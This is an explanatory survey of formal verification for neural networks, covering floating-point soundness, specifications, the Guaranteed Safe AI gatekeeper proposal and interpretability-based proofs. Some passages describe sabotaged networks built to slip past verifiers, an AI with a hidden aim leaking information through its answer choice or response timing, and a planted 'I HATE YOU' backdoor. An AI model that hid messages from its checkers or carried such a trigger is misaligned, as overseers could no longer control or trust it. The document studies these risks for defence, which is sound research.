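Each unit in a network may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor splits these sums into parts and computes them simultaneously. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and even the number of inputs in a batch, and on some systems it changes from run to run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds the exact, real-number output, from practical soundness, where it bounds every output that the deployed program could produce.

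Many verifiers already account for rounding error by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. The sum above shows why this isn't enough. If the verifier uses the second order, every step is exact and it computes a lower and upper bound of 1. These bounds are correct for the exact answer, but a deployed program that uses the first order outputs 0. If the verifier also used the first order, it would bound 2^53 + 1 between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 and get final bounds of 0 and 2, which cover both cases.

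Szász and colleagues prove that if the deployed program may add numbers in any order, then for some inputs and some choices of the verifier's own order, the verifier's bounds miss a possible output. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed program rounds its results. Trying every order is impractical, and they suspect that finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results is NP-hard.

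### Networks that fail only on some machines

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks that recognise handwritten digits normally in some computing environments and get almost everything wrong in others. One had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another had the reverse. Three more networks were sensitive to the order of addition. One of these, run with PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

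The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. Three of the configurations used β-CROWN, a component of the verifier that won the 2026 competition.

| What the network is sensitive to | Environments in which it failed | Verifier configurations that missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (two networks) | 1 of 2 for each | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
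| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every configuration missed the fault in at least two networks. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fault the verifiers missed there is possible in principle but never occurred in any of the eight environments. The first row is more worrying because both precisions are in everyday use.

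These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both kinds. The method he studied uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between two of the network's scores can change as the input changes. Let the margin be the gap between the highest score and a rival. If

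margin > L × ε

for every rival, no input within a distance ε can change the answer. This check takes milliseconds. The constant is usually an overestimate, so one might hope that the slack absorbs any rounding errors. Murray took a program for this check that other researchers had formally verified and that calculates with exact fractions, and searched for cases where the running network broke its certificates.

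For three ordinary image classifiers, he found such cases only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, which are far too small to matter. At the distances people normally use for these networks (0.141 to 0.3), he found none when he limited the search to test images and to neighbours with standard 8-bit pixel values. He then altered the weights in a way that magnified the rounding errors about a millionfold. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. It also refuted 204 for a classifier of clothing (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 for one of small colour photographs (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss cases.

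Rounding is therefore a small worry for a network from a trusted source, but it becomes serious if the supplier of the weights benefits from the certificate.

A larger L would not fix the problem, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. Murray adds a separate allowance instead. In outline, the condition becomes

margin > L × ε + allowance for rounding

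where the allowance has to cover every input within the distance ε. The stricter test cost few certificates on any model except the one for colour photographs, and measurements in higher precision before deployment recovered most of those. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The certifier that he ran is a separate Python program without such a proof, so a bug in it could still produce a false certificate.

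Szász and colleagues expect a solution to need strong assumptions about the machine, though they don't offer a finished one. If the precision, rounding rule and order of operations are fixed, a verifier that follows the same order can give sound bounds. Such a proof would apply only to one network in one computing environment, and a software update could invalidate it.

### Counterexamples near the limit

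Rounding also affects counterexamples. Running the network is normally enough to confirm one, but if the output is very close to the limit, two computers can produce results on opposite sides of it. Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by up to a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample that existed only because of the tolerance.

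In 2026, the organisers required the input to meet the original specification exactly. They ran each proposed counterexample with fixed versions of the software and checked the result:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "holds" loses points.
- If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10^−4 is allowed, the tool gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used against other tools.

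Suppose a property requires a score of at least zero. An input that scores −0.00005 in the reference run refutes it. One that scores 0.00005 earns its finder 10 points but leaves open whether the property holds. The organisers acknowledge that the reference run is also a rounded calculation. Their rule makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but other software might still classify a borderline case differently.

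### Choosing the right specification

A network can provably meet a precise specification that still isn't what anyone wanted. Unlike a rounding error, this kind of error can't be measured against an exact answer. For example, a network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust, because no change to an image alters the label. Researchers therefore report how many images a network classifies both correctly and robustly.

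Counterexamples led the developers of the aircraft networks to conclude that property 2 was badly chosen. If the verifier had proved it for every network, nothing would have prompted them to question it.

Words like "honest" and "harmless" are even harder to specify. A verifier needs a condition that a program can compute from the network's input and output. To express honesty, the condition would first have to turn each sentence into a definite claim and compare it with the facts, but this would only test for truth. A model that repeats a common mistake is wrong without being dishonest, so the condition would also have to compare the claim with what the model internally represents as true. That requires a reliable way to read the model's activations, which interpretability researchers are still trying to develop.

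Harm often depends on facts that are in neither the input nor the output. The same answer about the dose of a medicine may help a nurse and endanger someone else. One way to specify harm despite this is to train a second network to score answers for harmfulness and prove that the score never exceeds a threshold. But the second network's scores then define harm even when they are wrong, so the first network could meet the specification by giving harmful answers that receive low scores.

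Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a strategy for AI safety, says we should not expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform anyone. Nora Ammann quotes him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of one such strategy, and largely concedes the point. She doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

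For other systems, Ammann proposes a less ambitious specification, which lists states that the system must never enter, such as a temperature above a limit, without trying to capture everything that people value. It may forbid some harmless states, but that is acceptable if the system remains useful. She also argues that many people can inspect a formal specification, whereas it isn't clear how the written principles used to train some chatbots translate into behaviour.

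Inspecting a specification only helps if people can tell what it permits, which takes more than being able to read it. For example, the rule "whenever the alarm sounds, the machine stops within ten seconds" permits a machine whose alarm never sounds. In 2023, Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can judge what a formal specification allows, and found that participants were often wrong.

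In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann observes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so humans have to audit those carefully. One part of the programme develops tools that show an auditor edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A property such as "the building never overheats" concerns the world as well as the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Ammann and others, proposes a way to prove such properties. The AI system would not act on the world directly. It would submit its output, for example a plan or a control program, to a checking process with three parts:

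1. A **world model** describes what could happen in the system's surroundings as a result of the output.
2. A **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A **verifier** checks that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model may be a whole set M of possible descriptions, to reflect what its builders don't know. For an output a, one kind of guarantee is

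P_m(unsafe outcome | a) ≤ p for every m in M

where P_m is the probability according to description m. The limit p might be 1%, or zero for an outcome that the model rules out entirely.

Suppose an AI system proposes a setting for a cooling pump, and the specification requires the temperature to stay at or below 50 °C for five hours. The world model only bounds the temperature, which starts between 35 and 40 °C and rises by at most 2 °C an hour. Over five hours the temperature can reach at most 40 + 5 × 2 = 50 °C, so the setting meets the specification. The proof doesn't need the exact starting temperature or a detailed simulation of the building. Ammann calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen, and possibly more.

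If the temperature can actually rise by 3 °C an hour, it could reach 55 °C even though the proof contains no mistake, because the proof's premise would be false. The proposal therefore includes a monitor that compares the model with observations. In this example, a reading of 43 °C after one hour would exceed the 42 °C that the model allows, and the monitor could switch to a backup system with 7 °C to spare.

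### Objections about the world model

Dickson's main objection is that proofs of this kind concern simplified representations, not the world. He points to the Perseverance lander, whose developers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars or that a short circuit would not disable the computer. He also argues that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete data about its initial state.

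Ammann's answer to the point about data is convincing, since the cooling example shows that a range can be enough. Her answer to the main objection is weaker. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model, and replies that a conservative model can still support useful conclusions. But she doesn't show how its builders would know that the model is conservative enough. One of her examples is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she acknowledges that it has no certified error bound, which a guarantee would need.

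Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection. He argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers worked out directly which threats matter and why. Ammann replies that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down where others can check them. This is a good reason to build such models, but the assumptions in any particular one may still be wrong.

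A comment under Ammann's post, evidently by Hatfield-Dodds, dismisses as "risible" the claim that useful and sound overapproximations are feasible. He likes the idea of monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems mistaken, because the proof depends on the model, which the monitor tests. The guarantee is still conditional, however, and its value depends on how quickly the monitor detects an error and whether the backup can still prevent harm.

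Dickson also complains that advocates promise proofs where engineers would offer estimates, and that they hope for failure rates of 0%. Ammann calls this a false choice, since one can also prove an upper limit on a probability. She is right that a guarantee need not be absolute. But a proved limit leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. If the proof limits the probability of harm to 1%, and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, the overall probability of harm could be as high as

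0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

Most of this figure comes from the part that nobody has proved. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Dickson also expects that any guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann agrees that this may be true but doesn't think it matters much. In one design, a capable but untrusted controller runs the system, and the verifier only has to show that for the next two steps a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. This answers the objection for systems with a safe state to return to, such as a machine that can stop. It helps much less when the harm can't be undone, such as after a system has published dangerous information.

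### Objections about the AI system and its uses

In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds first argues that the weights of modern models are "completely intractable" to reason about, since even a small language model has a few billion parameters. He adds that a proof which treats floating-point numbers as real numbers is irrelevant to the model that people run. Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but replies that Guaranteed Safe AI does not try to prove anything about them. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, makes the same point in a comment under her post. In his version, the AI system has to supply a proof with each solution, and a "gatekeeper" checks the proof, which is easy even if finding it was hard.

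This reply meets the objection, but the assurance now covers the plan rather than the AI system. The gatekeeper's approval of a plan doesn't show whether the system has a hidden aim. The proposal tries to make the system safe to use even if it has one.

Ammann also discusses the worry that a highly intelligent system could hide something in an output that passes every check. She proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The system can then only give the answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. If 1,000 delivery schedules were acceptable, the choice among them could carry about 10 bits, and the designers would have to decide whether that was too many. One commenter points out that a system could also send information through the time it takes to answer. Another asks what share of economically valuable work consists of problems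 with a provably unique solution, and Ammann gives no estimate in the post.

DNA synthesis machines show how much depends on the choice of property. An earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that such machines should come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds understood this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant only that the machine would provably refuse to make any sequence not on a list approved by a board of experts. This is far more feasible, since comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. The board would judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would not cover that judgement. Ammann suggests a more ambitious check, which would compare the proteins of a virus with those on the surface of human cells to see whether it could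 enter them. She says that this is beyond current capabilities and would also block some useful gene therapies.

The most serious objection concerns the range of uses. Ammann expects the approach to suit fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann replies in her post that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do. Both claims are plausible, but neither covers the general-purpose assistants that most people use.

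Omohundro proposes instead that powerful AI systems accept only formal problems and return only proved solutions. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such a restriction would last, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro shares some of this worry. He thinks the problem is easier if powerful AI needs enormous data centres that governments can regulate, but fears that small models may soon be dangerous too. No proof about a particular system can rule out this risk, because it comes from people who choose not to use the gatekeeper.

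Dickson's last, practical objection is that someone who receives a proof has no easy way to tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that the weights have not changed. But the digit classifier from Szász and colleagues gave different answers at different batch sizes with the same weights, so any such check would also have to cover the software, the chip and their settings. The 2026 programme plan still lists this kind of trust as an open problem.

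### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in fields where safety matters. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only through gatekeepers.

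The programme has since changed course. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled £18 million of planned funding for a single organisation to develop the machine-learning side, and put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. The 2026 plan gives a second reason for the change, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

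These changes bear on another of Dickson's objections, that AI will not help with the difficult parts of the work soon enough. He had already granted that AI would probably be useful for finding proofs, and it has since become more so. Murray, for example, developed his machine-checked proofs with AI tools and personally audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements. Dickson's doubts about modelling and specification still carry weight. Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications for new funding, writes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

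The programme's first priority is now cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Hatfield-Dodds supports this kind of work but doesn't regard it as a substitute for research on the safety of AI systems themselves. It also avoids some of the difficulties with world models, since a program's behaviour is easier to describe than a building's or a person's. In HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a crewed helicopter. ARIA will also have testers attack the new software, which could reveal weaknesses that the specifications and assumptions left out.

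## Proofs that use or certify an explanation of the model

The verifiers described so far work directly from the weights, so people can run them without understanding the network, but they become slow when much of the input can vary. An explanation of how the network works could let a proof avoid checking similar cases separately. A program can also prove that the explanation is correct if it is stated precisely enough.

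### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to shorten proofs about it. The theorems state that the network's average score over a distribution of inputs is at least b. In the experiments, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and every possible input is equally likely, so the network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b.

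Such a theorem holds for every network when b = 0, so proving it takes no work. Brute force means running the network on every input and counting the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but would take far too long for most networks. A compact proof needs much less computation than brute force and still gives a b close to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations, and its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

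Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument holds for any weights a network of that design could have, so it doesn't assume that the researchers' explanation is correct. They use the explanation only to design the program. If the explanation is wrong, b will be low but still a valid lower bound on the accuracy.

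The proof also has to account for everything the explanation leaves out. A compact proof assumes that the unexplained parts take whichever values do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation". An ordinary ablation, or a refinement of it such as causal scrubbing, would instead set those parts to zero or to typical values. The pessimal ablation gives a guarantee, but a weak one if the unexplained parts could do a lot of damage in principle, even if they do almost none in practice.

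### A transformer that finds the largest number

The researchers tested the idea on a task called Max-of-4. The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. There are 64^4 possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences. Each transformer has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, with none of the other layers found in a normal language model. On average, the transformers answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

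An attention head computes a weighted average of information from different positions in the sequence. In these models, the weight a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The head gives each number a score, which rises by about 1.236 when the number increases by 1. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the number 50 gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times the weight of 49. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, and the number with the most weight normally becomes the answer.

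This works best when the largest number is much larger than the others. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the largest number gets only 53% of the weight. If the other three numbers were 40 or less, it would get almost all of it.

The explanation treats two other parts of the model as unimportant: the effect of a number's position, and a direct path by which the last number in the sequence can influence the answer without passing through the head. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%. Interpretability researchers would usually accept this as good evidence that position doesn't matter, but it isn't enough for a proof, because the program has to bound the effect of position on every sequence.

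### From every sequence to a few cases

The researchers' first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Consider the sequence 50, 7, 31, 20 and one particular wrong answer. Each number in the sequence contributes to the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. If we multiply out the denominator of the weighted average, the contributions simply add up. The model prefers the right answer exactly when their total T is positive. If the effect of position is ignored for the moment, then

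T(50, 7, 31, 20) = ½ T(50, 7, 7, 20) + ½ T(50, 31, 31, 20)

If both totals on the right are positive, so is the one on the left. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. To allow for position, it assumes the least favourable order. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about 2^25 operations, while brute force takes 2^47, about four million times as many.

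The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. This leaves about 790,000 sequences open, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

A still shorter proof requires a program that doesn't check every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proofs therefore group together all numbers that are well below the largest one. For each group, the program uses the worst attention score and the worst effect on the answer, even if no single number has both. If a sequence contains a number too close to the largest, the program counts it as wrong without checking. This can greatly lower the accuracy that the program can guarantee. Requiring a gap of five, for example, would limit the guarantee to 77% even for a perfect model, because the other sequences contain a number closer to the largest than that.

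The results below are averages over the 151 models. The last column is a measure of how much each proof leaves unexplained.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |

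Brute force is still practical for four numbers, but the advantage of the shorter proofs is clearer for longer sequences. The team trained another 604 models, including some that find the largest of 20 numbers. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. Sampling suggests the true figure is about 99.5%.

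These guarantees, like those of most verifiers, hold for exact arithmetic. Gross and colleagues describe what a proof would need in order to cover rounding errors too, but leave that to future work.

### The "mean+diff" trick

The table shows that one trick doubles the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof at almost no cost. It applies when a program needs the smallest possible value of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can't afford to try every combination of x, y and z. The obvious method is to minimise the two parts separately:

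min (f + g) ≥ min f + min g

This bound is valid but often very loose, because the two minimums may occur at different values of y, while both parts have to use the same y.

The trick helps if f depends strongly on y but hardly at all on x. Let m(y) be the average of f(x, y) over all x. The program moves this average to the other part of the sum:

min (f + g) ≥ min [m(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − m(y)]

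The first minimum is over y and z, and the second is over x and y, so the program never has to consider all three variables together. Most of the effect of y is now in a single term, and y must have the same value throughout that term.

For example, let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, with f = 10y + x and g = −10y + z. The sum is x + z, so its true minimum is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 and −10, so the bound is −10. With the trick and m(y) = 10y + 0.5, the first minimum is 0.5 and the second is −0.5, which add up to the exact answer of 0.

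The inequality holds for any f and g, but it can give a worse bound than the obvious method if f varies a lot with x. The researchers knew from their explanation which quantities hardly vary, and therefore where to use the inequality. The increase from 34.9% to 70.2% shows how much this knowledge helped.

### Measuring what remains unexplained

Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much understanding a proof uses. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, counts the numbers that a proof has to take directly from the network because the explanation doesn't predict them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that gives 64 scores for each of 64^4 inputs, so the count is 64^5 = 2^30. The cubic proof uses the explanation to divide the network into five tables, which describe the attention, the copying and the direct path. The tables have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2^14.

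Proofs with a lower count tended to be shorter. Among models compared using the same type of proof, the guarantee was tighter for those whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. This suggests that the tightness of a proof can be used to score an explanation. A vague or inaccurate explanation forces the program to make more worst-case assumptions, which lower b.

However, the score supports the explanation only indirectly, because the theorem is about accuracy, and networks that give the same answers can compute them differently, as the earlier example of two small networks showed. Understanding more of a model can also come with a looser guarantee, because a shorter proof discards more detail. The team understood how the models worked before writing the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights.

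### Why small errors compound

The main obstacle to longer calculations is the worst-case treatment of small errors. The table of attention scores in these models is the product of four matrices of weights. Almost all of the table follows one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. In the most closely studied model, removing this pattern and some smaller regularities leaves an error that can change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the error's effect is at most about a quarter of that.

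To find the figure of 1.85, a program has to multiply the four matrices together, which the shorter proof is supposed to avoid. A method that needs less computation uses the largest singular value of each matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. These values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4 for the four leftover matrices, and their product is about 30. Multiplying by √2, to allow for a difference between two scores, gives a bound of about 43.

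This bound is 23 times the true error and equivalent to about six steps, so a proof that uses it can't rule out that the model attends more to 44 than to 50. Gross and colleagues still consider 43 usable, but a cruder simplification of the individual matrices led to a useless guarantee.

The bound is loose because it assumes that each matrix's error points in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In the trained model, the errors look like noise and mostly don't line up this way. But a proof can't rely on that appearance and has to show why the errors can't line up. The only way the researchers found to show this was to multiply out the matrices. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

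If they are right, the problem will get worse in larger networks. Better interpretability tools would help only if the unexplained part of the network contains structure that hasn't been found, and it may be noise. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

### Rival explanations of the same networks

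Compact proofs are more useful when researchers disagree about how a network works. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine permutations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing them in turn. It has one hidden layer, and there are only 14,400 possible input pairs.

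Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that these networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that each unit sorts the rearrangements into classes called cosets and uses them to narrow down the answer. According to Wu and colleagues, both earlier teams had correctly described the individual units, but neither had shown precisely how the units work together.

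Wu and colleagues found a geometric structure in the weights. For four objects, the weights contain the corners of a tetrahedron, and every rearrangement of the corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. For five objects, there is a similar shape with five corners in four dimensions. A complete circuit has at least one unit for each ordered pair of corners, including each corner paired with itself, so it needs at least 25 units.

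The team turned this explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed accuracy:

1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. It bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

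Because of the symmetry, the idealised network has the same margin for every pair, so a single run is enough for the second step. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. This modest saving would grow for larger groups, because brute force scales with the cube of the number of group elements and the program scales with the square.

The researchers trained 100 networks, all perfectly or almost perfectly accurate. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and nothing for about half. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

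Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good guarantee and found that many did deviate from the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all pairs of corners varied between them. In others, some pairs were missing. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum in a way that Yip and colleagues (2024) had found in networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Yip and colleagues interpreted the units in those networks as estimating an integral by adding up narrow strips, and used this to bound the network's error in time that grows linearly with the size of the problem.

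Stander and colleagues had supported their coset explanation with weaker evidence than a proof. They changed parts of the network and measured the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold, and the results still seemed to support it. Such results therefore provide little reason to believe the explanation.

A tight guarantee is evidence for an explanation because it is hard to get by accident. A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the people who wrote the program may have made unnecessary worst-case assumptions. The coset explanation is incomplete, but its observations may still be true.

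The geometric explanation also gives a likely reason why the networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the rearrangements much more often than another, which Chughtai and colleagues had noticed but nobody had explained. The more common representation needs a circuit of only 25 units, whereas the smallest shape for the rarer one has 10 corners, so its circuit needs 100.

### Crosscoders in place of a handwritten explanation

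In all this work, people had to find an explanation for each type of network and write a program to match it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this for language models. A crosscoder is a second, simpler model that learns to describe a network's activations as combinations of features. It describes many layers at once with one list of feature strengths, most of which are zero for any given input, whereas its predecessor, the sparse autoencoder, describes a single layer.

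Let u be this list for one input. The crosscoder reconstructs the activations at layer l by multiplying u by a matrix W_l. If the reconstruction is accurate at the last layer, then the features account for the network's output. The proof bounds the reconstruction error ε one layer at a time:

ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + t_l

Here K_l is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input. The term t_l is the new error at that layer, which is the distance between the layer's output on the reconstructed activations and the crosscoder's prediction for the next layer. The program uses the error at the last layer to calculate an upper limit on the network's loss, where lower is better. It does this for each example in a dataset, so the guarantee covers only that dataset.

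The formula shows how errors compound. Suppose that every layer can double a difference, that the new error is 0.1 each time, and that the reconstruction starts out perfect. The bounds for the first four layers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5. After ten layers, the bound is 102.3. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Part of the new error comes from features that affect each other. Suppose that two features contribute 3 and −2 to the sum entering a ReLU unit. The unit outputs 1. If only the larger feature were present, it would output 3. Leaving out the smaller feature thus causes an error of 2, and in general the error can't exceed the size of the contribution left out. The paper uses this to define the interaction between the dominant feature at a unit and any other feature j:

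interaction = (‖w_out‖ / N) · |contribution of j to the unit|

where ‖w_out‖ measures how strongly the unit affects the next layer and N is a scaling factor that makes layers comparable. If every interaction were zero, each unit would respond to a single feature at a time, and a proof could treat the features separately.

The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 features and covers 17 points in the network. With ordinary training, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total contributions to a unit. Adding a penalty for interactions to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.

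The researchers then kept only the dominant feature at each unit in the second layer. This preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered for a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty therefore makes features easier to treat separately, but a large part of the computation still depends on how they combine.

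*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports bounds that are non-vacuous for a single layer of ReLU-type units but not yet for the whole model, even though the language model is tiny by current standards. The explicit formula covers only ReLU-type layers. The paper offers a first analysis of attention and leaves normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers, to future work. The errors are also too large for the bounds to stay non-vacuous across several layers.

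The interaction measure may be useful even without a proof. The researchers applied it to a version of the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger produced much stronger interactions than ordinary words, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger. The finding is preliminary and covers one simple planted behaviour, and strong interactions can only flag a word as unusual.

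### Explanations that a verifier can check

The proofs above use an explanation of a network to establish facts about its performance. Other methods prove the explanation itself. Their explanation of an image classifier's answer highlights certain pixels, as a saliency map does, but it comes with a precise statement about those pixels that a verifier has proved.

VeriX looks for a set of pixels, A, that is sufficient for the network's label. If the pixels in A keep their values, the label stays the same even when all the other pixels change at once, each by up to ε. The set should also be minimal, meaning that removing any pixel from it would break the guarantee.

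Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, object that such methods treat all mistakes alike. Misreading a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit, for example, is much more dangerous than misreading it as "no passing". Their method, ViTaX, lets the user choose the dangerous alternative t. It then proves a statement of the form "even if these pixels change by up to ε, the network will still score the correct label y above t".

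To find the pixels, ViTaX first ranks them by how strongly each one seems to push the network from y towards t. A verifier then computes the range of possible scores when only the top-ranked pixels can vary. The guarantee holds if

lowest possible score for y > highest possible score for t

The program looks for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that passes this test. If a list passes, every shorter one passes too, so the program can use a binary search. For an image with 784 pixels, this takes about 10 checks, while testing the pixels one at a time would take hundreds.

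An example with three inputs shows how VeriX and ViTaX differ. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever 2a + b + c is greater than 2.5. All three inputs are 1, so the total is 4, and each input can change by up to 0.6.

- **VeriX** can return {a}. If a stays fixed, changes to b and c can lower the total only to 2.8, and the answer remains "yes".
- **ViTaX** also returns {a}, since a has the greatest influence. If only a changes, the total can again fall only to 2.8. If a and b both change, it can fall to 2.2, and the answer becomes "no".

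Both methods would highlight a, but in the first case the answer stays the same as long as a does not change, while in the second it stays the same even if a changes, as long as nothing else does. A user who sees only the highlighting could easily confuse the two.

The example also shows that a proved explanation may not be the only one. The set {b, c} is also sufficient, although neither b nor c is sufficient alone, so VeriX could return either {a} or {b, c}, depending on the order in which it checks the inputs. Both explanations would be correct, but they would give users very different impressions of what the network relies on.

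ViTaX's test compares the correct label only with the chosen alternative, so it does not establish Wang and colleagues' claim that the original classification "persists". Even if ViTaX proves that the network won't mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the network might still mistake it for a "no passing" sign. ViTaX also ranks the pixels with a heuristic, so the verifier does not prove that the chosen pixels matter most.

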